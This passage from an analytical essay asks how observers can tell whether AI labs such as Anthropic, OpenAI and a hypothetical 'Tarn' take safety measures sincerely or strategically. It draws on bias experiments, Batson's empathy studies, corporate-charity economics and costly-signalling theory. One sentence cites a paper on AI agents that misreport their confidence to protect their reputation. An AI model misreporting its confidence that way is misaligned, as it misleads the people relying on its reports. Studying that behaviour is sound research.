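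The students had no reason to lie, since their guesses were private and a wrong one cost them money. They had no prior attachment to either side, because the researchers had assigned the roles. They seem to have read the same pages differently because of what they stood to gain. Telling students about the bias didn't help much, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. But when they were asked to write down the weaknesses of their own case, failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

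People at a lab have far more at stake than those students, and years to get used to their opinions. The experiments don't measure how large the effect is at Anthropic or OpenAI, but they do show that honesty in private doesn't rule it out. Suppose somebody leaked a message in which Amodei told his co-founders that the world would be safer with Anthropic in the lead. It would be good evidence that he wasn't pretending, but not that he would believe the same thing if he ran the company in fourth place.

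The bias is also more likely to affect some beliefs than others. Amodei has worried about superintelligence since at least 2013, so his later interests can't have produced that worry. The belief that the best response to the danger is for Anthropic to lead deserves more suspicion. It justifies the company's existence and its employees' shares, and according to Zarkesh it grew stronger as Anthropic moved up. Amodei says experience taught him how much the lead matters, and it may well have. A company can't find out what leadership is good for until it has some, so the timing fits both his explanation and bias.

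Zarkesh believes that Anthropic began with a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. In the letter's account, the trouble starts with the reasonable thought that altruists should want to keep Anthropic ahead if it is more likely than its competitors to do good. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify. This reasoning also depends on the competitors being worse, so a charitable reading of Anthropic can rest on a cynical reading of them. The more charitably Anthropic views OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend its own acceleration as a safety measure, which gives the company an incentive to keep distrusting its rivals.

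Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and which frontier labs normally guard closely. Labs could use the figures to agree on a pace of development. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", made with no assurance that competitors would reciprocate, but grants that OpenAI may expect limits based on perplexity to suit it. Anthropic now has to judge OpenAI's motives from a measure that may benefit OpenAI, just as Anthropic's critics have to judge its motives from measures that may benefit Anthropic. If Anthropic dismisses the disclosure as strategic only because OpenAI may benefit, it can't complain when Sacks or LeCun dismisses Anthropic's measures for the same reason.

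The letter is one person's testimony, and people who quit have their own motives for believing they were right to leave. But Zarkesh gives Anthropic much credit for recent sacrifices, including the decision to delay its next large training run, and admits to noticing the extent of "my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving. The experiments would lead us to expect an honest employee to miss such reasoning while still at the company.

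Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes a harsher charge in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argues that the company doesn't behave sensibly even by its leaders' stated view of the world. They say they can't stop the race and can only run it more safely than the competition. Soares isn't sure whether that excuse is good enough, but he has no doubt that anyone who relies on it must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that force them to race.

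So if the charitable reading is right, we should expect lab leaders to speak plainly, because that is among the easiest ways to change those circumstances. In September the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to So8res, Amodei changed the subject to whether Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was mainly worried about Anthropic. Hubinger, Amodei's head of alignment science, had publicly answered yes to the same question.

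The evasion fits poorly with the charitable reading, but also with one cynical reading. If Anthropic used talk of extinction as marketing, the television interview gave its chief executive a chance to promote the company, and he didn't take it. His answer fits better with a company that was about to sell shares and had commercial and legal reasons to be careful about what it said. Still, one interview is weak evidence, and people can dodge questions about things they believe. Soares's broader charge is also limited as evidence about motive. People who are sure that smoking kills still smoke, so a gap between what Anthropic's leaders say and what the company does may come from weakness, or from a bias about what the danger requires of them, rather than from disbelief in the danger.

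Readers have biases as well. Karpf saw a split between admirers and sceptics of Amodei's September essay. We should expect that split if a sincere man and a huckster were about equally likely to write the essay, but in that case reading it should not have changed either group's confidence. If both groups became more confident, they had counted their old opinions again as new evidence.

Karpf's own article shows how hard it is to keep the two apart. He trusts Amodei's word but not that of Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who both welcomed the same proposal. He may be right to trust one of them more, since people can earn different reputations. But then he is judging them by their reputations and has learned nothing about any of the three from their endorsements.

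## How have researchers separated self-interest from other motives elsewhere?

Calvin and Amodei each argued from a list he had chosen himself. Psychologists and economists have made more progress with mixed motives by changing what people gain from a good deed while keeping the good it does the same. Whether people continue once the gain is removed shows whether the deed depended on it.

### A stranger's electric shocks

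Lincoln claimed he rescued the piglets for his own peace of mind. Thomas Hobbes gave a similar reason for an act of charity two centuries earlier, according to an anecdote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. When asked why he had given alms to a beggar, Hobbes replied that the gift relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it.

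Butler would have answered that such distress already shows concern for somebody else. But Hobbes's explanation also predicts that people who only want to stop feeling upset will choose the easiest way to do so, and walking away is usually easier than helping.

Psychologists had long assumed that all deliberate action is self-interested (Batson and Shaw, *Evidence for Altruism*, 1991). C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, suspected that people who feel empathy (sympathy and compassion) for someone in trouble want to help for that person's sake, and he tested this in 1981.

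Forty-four female students each watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was an actor on a recording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Elaine explained after two trials that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. An assistant suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would.

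Batson's team told some observers that if they refused, they could go home, and told others that they would have to watch eight more trials. The team also gave each observer a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Some observers saw answers that closely matched their own from several weeks earlier, and others saw very different ones. Earlier research had suggested that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them.

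That made four groups of eleven. The table gives the share of each group who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Free to leave | Must keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Taking Elaine's place helped her equally in all four groups, but the observer's private benefit differed between the columns. Observers who had to keep watching could escape an unpleasant sight only by helping, while the others could also escape it by going home. If Hobbes was right that everyone acts from self-interest, far fewer people should have helped when they could leave (left-hand column) than when they had to stay (right-hand column), regardless of who Elaine seemed to be.

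The top row fits this well. Most observers who felt they had little in common with Elaine helped her when they would otherwise have had to watch, and left when they could. But observers who thought she was like them helped at least as often when they could leave as when they had to watch. The rise from 82% to 91% is only one person, so it could easily be chance. The gap between the two groups who were free to leave is much harder to explain by chance. If Elaine's questionnaire had made no difference, a gap that wide in that direction would turn up about once in a thousand experiments.

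Batson's team found the same pattern in several further experiments, with one exception. In a 1983 study, they told observers that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a lot of empathy tended to leave if they could. Their concern was real, but only strong enough to outweigh mild shocks. The same people could easily have produced both results, but a critic who had run only the 1983 study would have concluded that empathy is a sham, and a defender who had run only the 1981 one would have thought people more selfless than they are.

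### Other reasons to help Elaine

The 1981 result counts against only one selfish motive. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists three ways people can gain by helping someone they feel for: relieving their own distress, avoiding punishment or earning a reward. Batson and his colleagues spent the following decades testing versions of each.

People may also help others to avoid the punishment of disapproval. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet, and the researchers asked some of them to imagine her feelings. The students then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to befriend her. Some believed that the experimenter would read the notes and that Janet would learn if they refused. For others, the researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous forms, and promised that Janet would never know anyone had asked. If fear of disapproval explained why empathy makes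 people helpful, secrecy should have removed empathy's effect. But even in secret, students who had been asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than the others did.

People might help someone for the pleasure of seeing them recover, a motive psychologists call *empathic joy*. This motive should be weaker in people who don't expect to find out whether the person recovered. In the first of three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), some participants expected to hear whether the woman they helped had improved and others did not. None of the three experiments produced the results the empathic joy theory predicted.

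In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson agreed that Batson had refuted the cruder forms of egoism, but thought that a subtler one could still explain his results. The observers who felt for Elaine might have stayed because they knew they would feel guilty if they left. Batson replied in *Unto Others* (2000), a review named after their book, that experiments had already ruled out the explanations they offered. His group had tested guilt in 1988. It gave some participants an excuse for refusing, such as the news that most people asked before them had said no, and found that people who felt empathy still helped. This is good evidence that they weren't helping to avoid guilt that an excuse would relieve. They could still have expected to feel guilty whatever the excuse, but someone who expects that seems to care a good deal about the victim.

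Another objection is that leaving the room may not stop an observer from worrying about Elaine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, hardly anyone who left their mother in grave distress would expect to forget about it on the way home. If the high-empathy observers expected to keep worrying, helping was their only way to get relief, and Hobbes's theory predicts the same results as Batson's. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to forget the victim. Empathy still led to helping when people expected to forget easily.

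Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1997 that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so that helping her is a way of helping oneself. They had people pick a pair of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to someone, and asked how readily they would call the two of them "we". But feeling close to a person is different from believing that you *are* that person, and only that belief would make helping her selfish. Batson's group also found problems with Cialdini's methods, and when they fixed those problems, the effect of empathy reappeared.

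In *Altruism* (2010), the philosophers Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder judged that this research had made illuminating progress without settling the debate. Stich and Doris also co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, which raises a selfish motive that Batson's sealed envelopes could not rule out. Many people believe that God knows what they decide and may punish them for refusing to help. This explanation is easy enough to test, even though it sounds like a desperate move. If fear of God explains the results, empathy should have much less effect on atheists.

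This dispute differs from Adler's conversation with Popper mainly in that the egoists' explanations could be tested. The egoists changed their explanation after almost every experiment, but each new one made a specific prediction about who would help and when. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues also found clear support for the link between empathy and helping in a larger, preregistered online study of 680 people.

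Ruling out every selfish explanation for helping wouldn't show that people help out of concern for the victim. They may instead want to uphold a principle such as fairness, or follow the custom where they live. Batson conceded that nobody had good evidence on whether people pursue principles for their own sake. Custom may also lead an engineer at an AI lab to insist on testing a model for dangerous abilities, because that is what responsible labs do, with neither profit nor catastrophe in mind. This engineer would do the same without the private benefit, so an observer could easily mistake professional habit for fear of AI.

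### Three reasons for a company to do good

Economists have sorted companies' reasons for doing good in a way that lets researchers test for them. The usual starting point is a 2010 paper by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, which *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) summarises.

In the first kind of corporate responsibility, good deeds raise profits. They may attract customers and recruits, or placate regulators. In the second, a company does good on behalf of its stakeholders. Its customers, employees or investors accept higher prices, lower wages or lower returns because the company can support a cause more easily than they could by themselves. In the third, managers or directors use shareholders' money to support their own causes. The economist Milton Friedman complained about this in 1970.

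Only the first kind matches the cynical reading of AI labs, though the second can look the same in a lab's accounts. If researchers will work for less at a lab that delays dangerous models, the delay saves the lab money on salaries, but only because the researchers care about the danger. In the third kind, a founder might hold back a lucrative model out of fear, without asking the investors. That founder is sincere in this report's sense, but Friedman would have said they were spending other people's money. The founder may also enjoy the praise, so this kind has a selfish version too.

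### Charity in the right district

In 2010, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to the Joe Baca Foundation, a charity in San Bernardino, California. Joe Baca was the local member of Congress and sat on the House committee that oversees financial services. At the time, Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees, and its lobbyists were working on several financial issues.

Walmart has customers in San Bernardino and gives money to thousands of charities, so a grant there is not enough to show that it was seeking political influence. Bertrand and colleagues therefore studied 324 foundations belonging to large American companies between 1998 and 2014. They used tax returns to identify which charities received grants, and lobbying records to identify which issues each company lobbied on. For each member of Congress, they then counted how many of those issues were handled by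 committees the member sat on.

Members of Congress join and leave committees, often for reasons unrelated to any particular company. A member's joining or leaving the banking committee doesn't change how many people in the district need a food bank. So if a bank's foundation gives more to the food bank when the member joins, the need for food can't easily explain the increase.

The researchers compared each foundation's giving in a district with its giving there at other times, which removed the effect of long-standing ties such as a local head office. They also controlled for anything that made a district attract more or less charity from everyone in a given period. The remaining changes in giving still followed the committee seats. When a member left Congress and a less senior one took over, donations to the district fell and later recovered. In a separate comparison, charities with a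 politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive corporate grants as charities of similar size in the same state and field.

To estimate how much of the giving was political, the researchers used a second kind of donation as a yardstick. Many companies have a political action committee, or PAC, which gives money to candidates' campaigns. If the overlap between a company's issues and a member's committees rose by 10%, PAC donations to the member rose by about 6.4%, and charity in the district rose by about 0.4%. Now suppose that PAC money is purely political and that politically motivated charity responds just as strongly. The rest of the charity doesn't respond at all, so it dilutes the response in proportion to its share:

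*political share of charity = response of charity ÷ response of PAC money = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3%*

That share of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 comes to about $1.13 billion, two and a half times what PACs gave to candidates in a year. In other versions of the analysis, the share is as high as 15.9%.

The study puts a number on mixed motives, but the number is rough because it assumes that a committee seat makes charity and PAC donations more useful to the company by the same proportion. If the seat does twice as much for PAC donations as for charity, the political share doubles to 12.6%. The study also covers only foundations, since companies don't have to disclose which charities they give to directly. A company that wanted to hide a favour would probably give directly.

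The study also doesn't show that the other 93.7% was free of self-interest. That money wasn't tied to committee seats, but some of it may have bought good publicity or pleased employees. And because 6.3% is a share of the dollars, it could come from a few entirely political donations or from many slightly political ones, so we can't tell from the study which kind Walmart's $6,000 was.

Still, a cynic who had said in 1998 that companies use charity to court politicians would have been right.

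### Easy money and other people's money

Companies that do a lot of good also tend to be profitable, which admirers of corporate responsibility take as evidence that good deeds raise profits. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and José Scheinkman suspected that profits might instead fund the good deeds. In *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (2012), they used the internet bubble of the late 1990s as a test. Rising share prices suddenly made it easier for companies short of money to raise it, and had less effect on companies that already had plenty.

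They measured good deeds with scores from KLD, a firm that rated large companies on such things as pollution and the treatment of workers. During the bubble, the scores of companies that had been short of money rose relative to those of richer companies. Both the improvement and the easy money were temporary. They concluded that whether companies do good depends partly on whether they can afford it.

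This supports the earlier assumption that a concerned lab might refuse costly measures when money is short and accept them when it has plenty. It also means that a critic can't prove a profit motive by showing that the most successful labs take the most precautions. But the study doesn't prove that the companies had nobler motives. A company that is short of cash may also put off a good deed that would be profitable, such as insulating its warehouses to save on heating, until it has more money. The first of Bénabou and Tirole's kinds therefore explains what companies did during the bubble almost as well as the third.

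Ing-Haw Cheng, Hong and Kelly Shue studied the third kind directly in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, first circulated in 2013. They also used KLD's scores. Their first test relied on a tax change in 2003, when the United States cut the top federal rate on dividends to 15%. A manager who owned shares could then keep more of each dollar the company paid out, so giving the company's money away cost that manager more personally.

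The effect of the tax cut should depend on how much of the company the managers owned. Managers with few shares would barely notice it. Managers with a very large stake were already giving away mostly their own money, so they had little waste to cut. If managers had been indulging themselves, good deeds should have fallen most at companies whose managers owned a moderate stake, which is what happened. There is no obvious reason why a general change in fashion around 2003 would have produced that pattern.

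Their second test used shareholder votes on proposals to supervise managers more closely. A company where such a proposal gets 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it gets 49%, but the proposal passes only at the first. After these close votes, good deeds grew more slowly at companies where the proposal had passed.

The results support the cynical view that managers do good deeds for their own benefit, but contradict the cynical view that companies do them for profit. If good deeds had been profitable, managers with more at stake and closer supervision should have done more of them. Alternatively, impatient shareholders may have stopped measures that would have paid off later. The tests also can't distinguish a manager who cares about rivers from one who likes receiving awards for protecting them, because both would cut back once it began to cost them their own money. And close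 shareholder votes provide little evidence about companies where one manager controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

### What a handful of labs can't provide

All these tests relied on something outside the helper's control to change the private benefit. Batson decided who could go home, and turnover in Congress determined who sat on which committee. It would be much harder to learn anything from companies that had chosen their own tax rates. AI labs sometimes face outside changes, such as a chip shortage or a new export rule, but these often affect every lab at once, leaving no unaffected lab for comparison.

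The comparison also requires the good done to stay the same, and in AI it seldom does. The food bank was equally useful before and after its representative changed committees. But a model that can find flaws in any company's software is both more dangerous and more valuable than its predecessor. When a lab restricts such a model, the danger and the potential profit have usually both grown, and it is hard to find a case where only one changed.

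The small number of labs is a worse problem. Bertrand and colleagues had 626,661 combinations of foundation, district and two-year Congress. Suppose there are six frontier labs, all taking the same precaution, and a lottery removes the private benefit for three of them. Those three drop the precaution and the other three keep it. Even this result, the best possible for a cynic, has a one in twenty chance of occurring if three labs were going to drop the precaution regardless of the benefit, because the lottery could happen to pick those three. With four labs and two picked, the chance is one in six. Real labs also differ in their investors, products and access to chips, any of which could explain why one held back a model and another didn't.

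Counting every decision each lab makes would provide more cases, but a lab's decisions aren't independent of one another. Batson's students also didn't know he was studying their motives, whereas labs know that people are watching, and a lab that has read its critics knows which sacrifices would impress them.

People who argue about AI labs can fully meet only one condition, making the prediction before seeing the result. Economists who work with old records can't easily prove that they did this, even when their theory implies a pattern as odd as the one Cheng, Hong and Shue found. People who argue about AI labs can write down what they expect before the next release, and the only risk to them is being wrong.

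The corporate studies can also help people decide how suspicious to be of an AI lab before they examine its conduct. Large companies use some of their good deeds to gain influence in Washington, so it would be naive to assume that an AI lab would never do this. But the best estimate of the share of corporate charity used this way is far below half, even in the versions least flattering to the companies. The estimate also comes from banks, retailers and manufacturers, and it may not carry over to AI labs, because few of those companies had founders who thought their product might cause human extinction.

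## What observations would tell sincere, strategic and mixed labs apart?

Intelligence officers often have to guess what a foreign government intends from a few ambiguous reports. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised a method for this, which *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out step by step. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then asks whether each piece of evidence is more likely under one explanation than another.

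The same layout works for AI labs. The mixed column below assumes a lab that cares about harm but will give up only a limited amount of money to prevent it.

| What to look at | Sincere account | Strategic account | Mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the lab voiced the concern | Before it could profit from it | Once it could profit from it | Before, but more loudly afterwards |
| Measures nobody outside can see | Continue | Lapse | The cheap ones continue |
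| Reasons people give in private | The danger | Sales, press or rivals | Both, with arguments about the price |
| Rivals copying a measure | The lab helps them | The lab resists, unless copying hurts them more | The lab helps until it would lose a big advantage |
| Rules that would bind the lab most | The lab supports them | The lab prefers rules that bind others more | The lab supports those it can afford |
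| What the measure fits | The danger | The audience | The danger first, then the audience |
| Restraint as its cost rises | Would continue with no private benefit at all | Stops once the cost exceeds the private benefit | Goes beyond that point, then stops at a limit |

### Early warnings, hidden work and private messages

If Tarn's founder had written in 2015, as a graduate student, that nobody should release a model that can break into hospitals, the warning couldn't have been a sales pitch, because there was nothing to sell. Such evidence is hard to fake because a strategic lab can't backdate an essay, although it can hire someone who wrote one or search its employees' old posts for a suitable warning. Early warnings may also have brought benefits that are easy to forget, such as a grant from a funder who shared the fear. As with Amodei's 2013 debate, an early warning from a lab's present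 leaders is strong evidence that their fear is real, but much weaker evidence that it caused this year's delay.

Tarn also tests models that it uses only inside the company. If Tarn only wants a reputation for care, those tests waste money, and we would expect it to cut them when budgets are tight. If it fears its models, we would expect it to keep testing, because a model can do damage even when nobody outside the company is watching. Batson used sealed envelopes to get the same sort of evidence about his students.

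But a lab is never completely unobserved. Its researchers can see the tests and may quit if the tests stop, and managers who expect a leak or a lawsuit will behave as though outsiders were already watching. Some hidden precautions also protect the business, so Tarn would guard its model files against thieves even if it cared only about sales. A hidden measure is strong evidence of sincerity when it has no commercial use and most of the staff don't know about it, but few measures are like that. A hidden measure that lapsed is weaker evidence for the strategic account, since people who sincerely worry about safety also get busy and cut corners.

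Private messages can be strong evidence that a lab is strategic, but finding no incriminating ones is only weak evidence that it is sincere. Executives at a sincere lab will also discuss sales, because they run a business, so an email that mentions revenue doesn't count against them. It matters more which argument settled a decision and whether anyone admits to not believing the public one. Suppose 30% of strategic labs would leave behind a message saying that nobody there believes the warnings but that they help sales, and 2% of sincere labs would, perhaps as a joke. Finding such a message would multiply the odds that the lab is strategic rather than sincere by 15. Finding none after a thorough search would multiply the odds that it is sincere by only 1.4, because most strategic labs wouldn't have written it down either.

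A strategic lab can appear sincere in its internal emails if its executives write carefully. They know that courts can demand those emails, and some write accordingly. Even candid emails show only that people believe what they say, and people can come to believe what suits them, as the students in the Texas lawsuit experiment did.

### Rivals, rules and audiences

Tarn develops a filter that stops its models from helping people break into hospitals. If a rival copies it, hospitals are safer but Tarn loses a selling point. A lab that mainly wants safe hospitals would probably publish the design and answer the rival's questions. A lab that wants the selling point would probably praise the filter in a glossy report and leave out the details that make it work.

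Even a strategic lab will share a filter that slows its rivals' models more than its own, and even a sincere lab may keep a filter's details secret because attackers could use them to get round it. The best test is therefore whether Tarn gives away a measure that would help its closest competitor as much as itself and whose details are useless to attackers. Doing so would be moderately strong evidence of concern, though it may also earn Tarn goodwill from researchers and regulators.

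A lab's support for a law is easy to misread, because the company that pays the most to comply may be hurt the least. A testing requirement that costs Tarn $10 million and a small rival $5 million might be a nuisance to Tarn but put the rival out of business. Critics who allege regulatory capture have this kind of rule in mind. A sincere lab should also support rules that hurt it more than anyone else, if they make AI safer.

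Tarn can imitate this cheaply by endorsing a bill that is unlikely to pass. If the bill would cost Tarn $100 million and the endorsement raises its chance of passing from 2% to 3%, Tarn's expected loss is only $1 million. If the endorsement would raise the chance from 40% to 60%, the expected loss is $20 million, and the endorsement is strong evidence of concern unless Tarn gets something comparable in return. A critic should also check what Tarn's lobbyists and trade association are asking for in private. Opposition to a bill is weaker evidence, since a worried lab may think the bill is bad.

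Binding rules are also informative because they constrain a lab's future leaders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is what the paper calls type shift. Leaders and their aims change, so an honest signal of today's intentions may be a poor guide to tomorrow's. A lab's intentions may likewise change under its next chief executive. Leaders who are afraid of AI therefore have a reason to want a law that their successors can't drop, whereas a strategic leader would rather keep the choice open.

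We can tell whether a lab chooses safety measures to reduce danger or to satisfy an audience only when those aims require different measures. Suppose security experts think Tarn's model could do the most harm by exploiting ageing software in hospital pumps, while journalists worry that it will write ransom notes. A sincere Tarn should spend the most on protecting the pumps, and change its spending when the evidence about the danger changes. A strategic Tarn should focus on preventing ransom notes, especially around a launch. It could copy the safety plan of a lab that does care, but it would then have to pay for work on pumps that gets no press coverage.

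Outsiders often don't need secret documents to judge how well a lab's precautions fit the danger, as with the breadth of Anthropic's biology filter. The fit is moderate evidence of motive at best, because a sincere lab may be bad at judging danger. When the public and the experts fear the same thing, the fit is no evidence of motive.

### Costs that a selfish lab would not pay

Any company can say it cares about safety without giving anything up. Scholars of international relations face the same problem with governments' promises and threats, so they look for costly signals, which are statements or actions that require the sender to give something up. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies the idea to AI and describes four types of costly signal. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

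Tarn *ties its hands* if it publicly promises never to sell a model that fails an outside test. The promise costs nothing while Tarn keeps it, but breaking it would hurt Tarn's reputation. Tarn pays *sunk costs* at the start and never gets them back, such as $20 million for a testing laboratory. *Instalment costs* fall due later whatever Tarn does, such as the fees under a ten-year inspection contract that it can't cancel. Tarn also pays *reducible costs* at the start, but can earn them back through its later conduct. For example, it might deposit $50 million with a trustee, who returns the money if Tarn sells no dangerous model for five years.

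Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, derived these types from two questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. Quek also tested how convincing each type is in four experiments, in which 1,707 American adults read about an invented country that threatened war over territory, with a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale running up to "extremely costly". With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, people found a low-cost threat no more credible than a costless one, and only the high-cost threat persuaded them. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low. However, these results concern what people believe, and a lab that merely wanted to look sincere could use them to choose the least costly signal that would convince people.

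Whether the belief is justified depends on who else would pay the same cost. Patell and Guest argue that sunk and instalment costs are poor evidence of restraint when the stakes are very high. These costs are the same whatever a state does afterwards, so a state that plans to attack can pay them and still attack later. It may even be more willing to pay than a peaceful state, because it gains more if its rivals trust it. Similarly, if Tarn planned to sell a dangerous model in two years, it might gladly build a testing laboratory now.

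Tied hands and reducible costs are different because they change which later actions are profitable. If selling a dangerous model would lose Tarn its $50 million deposit, even a purely selfish Tarn won't sell one for a profit of $30 million. The deposit protects the public, but it makes Tarn's good behaviour less useful as evidence of motive, since a selfish lab and a worried one would now act alike. If the model would earn $500 million, though, the deposit won't stop a selfish lab. Patell and Guest have the same worry about states, which could stand to gain dominance over all the others.

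So it is often better to ask what a lab that didn't care about safety would have lost by adopting a measure than what this lab lost. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, show mathematically that an honest signal can be harmless or even beneficial to the sender, as long as a faker would lose more than it gained by sending it. Many biologists used to think that honest signals had to burden the sender, like a peacock's tail.

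*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) supports this with an experiment on 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly labelled some students high-quality and others low-quality. They sent a strong or a weak signal to other students, who decided whether to give them a prize worth 1,200 forints. In one version, high-quality senders earned 100 forints for the strong signal and 300 for the weak one. Low-quality senders paid 1,500 forints for the strong signal, more than the prize was worth, and nothing for the weak one. Honesty was very high even though honest senders earned money from the strong signal, and the cost of faking affected the results much more than the cost of being honest.

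A safety measure may make money for a sincere lab and still be good evidence of its sincerity, if the measure would be less profitable for an insincere lab. Suppose Tarn gives its five most worried engineers the power to block any release. If Tarn's leaders share the engineers' fears, the veto costs the lab little, because the leaders would have held back most of the same models anyway. It may also attract recruits. If the leaders don't share those fears, the engineers will keep blocking models that the leaders want to sell. The delay in the earlier example was not evidence of sincerity, because it was equally profitable for both kinds of lab.

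### What did the lab expect to lose?

A lab decides based on what it expects, so a critic has to judge the cost of a measure by the lab's forecast at the time. Say Tarn delays a model because of the danger, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it will lose $50 million to a rival and a 30% chance that the rival's product will fail and the delay will earn it $10 million. On average, it expects to lose $32 million. Then the rival's product fails. Someone who later reads Tarn's accounts will see that the delay made $10 million and may call it shrewd, but a lab with that forecast that cared only about money would have released the model. It is just as easy to mistake a bad bet for a sacrifice, as when a lab delays a launch in the hope of higher prices and loses its customers.

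People find it hard to ignore how things turned out when judging a decision. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to rate decisions in medical stories. Participants rated the same decision higher when it had ended well, even if they said that outcomes should not count.

The best record of what a lab expected is a forecast made for another purpose, such as a loan application or an order for chips, where a mistake would cost the lab money. A press release's estimate of how much the lab is giving up is much weaker evidence. Past results also indicate what a lab expected. If five of Tarn's supposedly costly delays in a row made a profit, its leaders can hardly have expected to lose money on the sixth.

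A proper forecast also includes slow gains, mainly reputation. Game theorists showed in the early 1980s that a selfish player may act like an honest one to build a reputation. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on AI agents that misreport their confidence, builds on that work with a model in which the agent has to trade immediate reward against future reputation. A strategic Tarn could likewise accept one loss after another to build its reputation. But it should stop when a single prize is worth more than everything it could still gain from that reputation. A lab's conduct when the most money is at stake is therefore better evidence than a string of small sacrifices.

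### Where does a mixed lab stop?

A mixed account is probably the most believable of the three for most companies, but it is also the easiest to leave vague. If Tarn takes a costly measure, its concern explains that, and if Tarn refuses one, its interest in money explains that too. Anyone who proposes a mixed account therefore has to say where the concern runs out. One way is to name a ceiling, the most that Tarn would lose overall to prevent a particular harm. Tarn then takes a measure whenever

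*cost of the measure < private benefit + ceiling*

On the strategic account, the ceiling is zero. On the sincere account, it is higher than the full cost of the measure, so Tarn would act even with no private benefit. If Tarn needed both motives, the ceiling is between zero and the full cost. The table applies this to three measures that each cost $60 million and prevent the same amount of harm but bring Tarn different private benefits.

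| Private benefit | Strategic (ceiling $0) | Mixed (ceiling $30 million) | Sincere (ceiling $100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| $40 million | Refuses | Takes it | Takes it |
| None | Refuses | Refuses | Takes it |

If Tarn takes the measure that brings in $40 million, that counts strongly against the strategic account, but defenders can't call Tarn sincere until they see what it does when it has nothing to gain. Its behavior in that case is the strongest evidence in the comparison, provided that the estimates of cost and benefit are sound. A strategic lab could imitate a sincere one there only by losing money, which makes sense only if the critic has missed some further benefit.

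The ceiling is a free parameter, a number that can be adjusted to fit the facts. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, warn that a close fit gives little support to a theory with free parameters unless we also know which plausible results the theory could not have fitted. Suppose Tarn has accepted overall losses of $10 million and $25 million and refused one of $70 million, all to prevent similar harms. Any ceiling between $25 million and $70 million fits these decisions. This is weak evidence for the account, because some ceiling would have fitted unless Tarn had refused a smaller loss than one it accepted. New decisions would test the account better. It predicts that Tarn will accept a loss of $15 million and refuse one of $90 million, and either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

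A ceiling can rise with the size of the danger or with the lab's revenue, as long as the critic fixes the rule beforehand, for example at 2% of annual sales. It can also be something other than a sum of money. If Anthropic gives up money more readily than freedom of action, as suggested earlier, the limit is outside control. The title of Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* implies a ceiling, but "afford" needs a figure before the next promise is tested, or it will just describe whichever promises Anthropic turns out to have kept.

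### Writing down what would change your mind

The last step of Heuer's method is to name in advance the events that would suggest the analyst is wrong. A sceptic could do this for one decision by Tarn. In August, Tarn announces that it will sell a new model called Heron only to hospitals and security firms until hospitals have repaired the flaws Heron can find. Engineers expect the repairs to take until the end of January. At first the limit costs Tarn nothing, because it has no chips to serve more customers. New chips will arrive in batches from September, so the lost sales will grow every month while hospitals that haven't finished the repairs remain in danger. Batson and the economists arranged or found similar situations, in which the private benefit changed without much change in the good done.

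| Entry | What the sceptic writes in August |
|---|---|
| Decision | Tarn limits Heron to hospitals and security firms until the repairs are finished |
| Expected cost | After counting goodwill, $5 million in September, $10 million in October, $20 million in November and $40 million in each of the next two months. Source: the forecast Tarn gave its lenders |
| Strategic account | Tarn opens sales to everyone by the end of October |
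| Mixed account | Tarn will lose up to $15 million a month, so it opens sales between November and January |
| Sincere account | Tarn waits for the repairs, even at $40 million a month |
| Confidence now | Strategic 40%, mixed 40%, sincere 20% |
| If sales open in September or October | Strategic 76%, mixed 19%, sincere 5% |
| If sales open later but before the repairs are finished | Strategic 17%, mixed 72%, sincere 11% |
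| If Tarn waits for the repairs | Strategic 9%, mixed 27%, sincere 64% |
| What will not count | Speeches, awards and Tarn's own statements about its motives |
| What would cancel the test | Late chips, repairs finished before November, or a government order to keep the limit |
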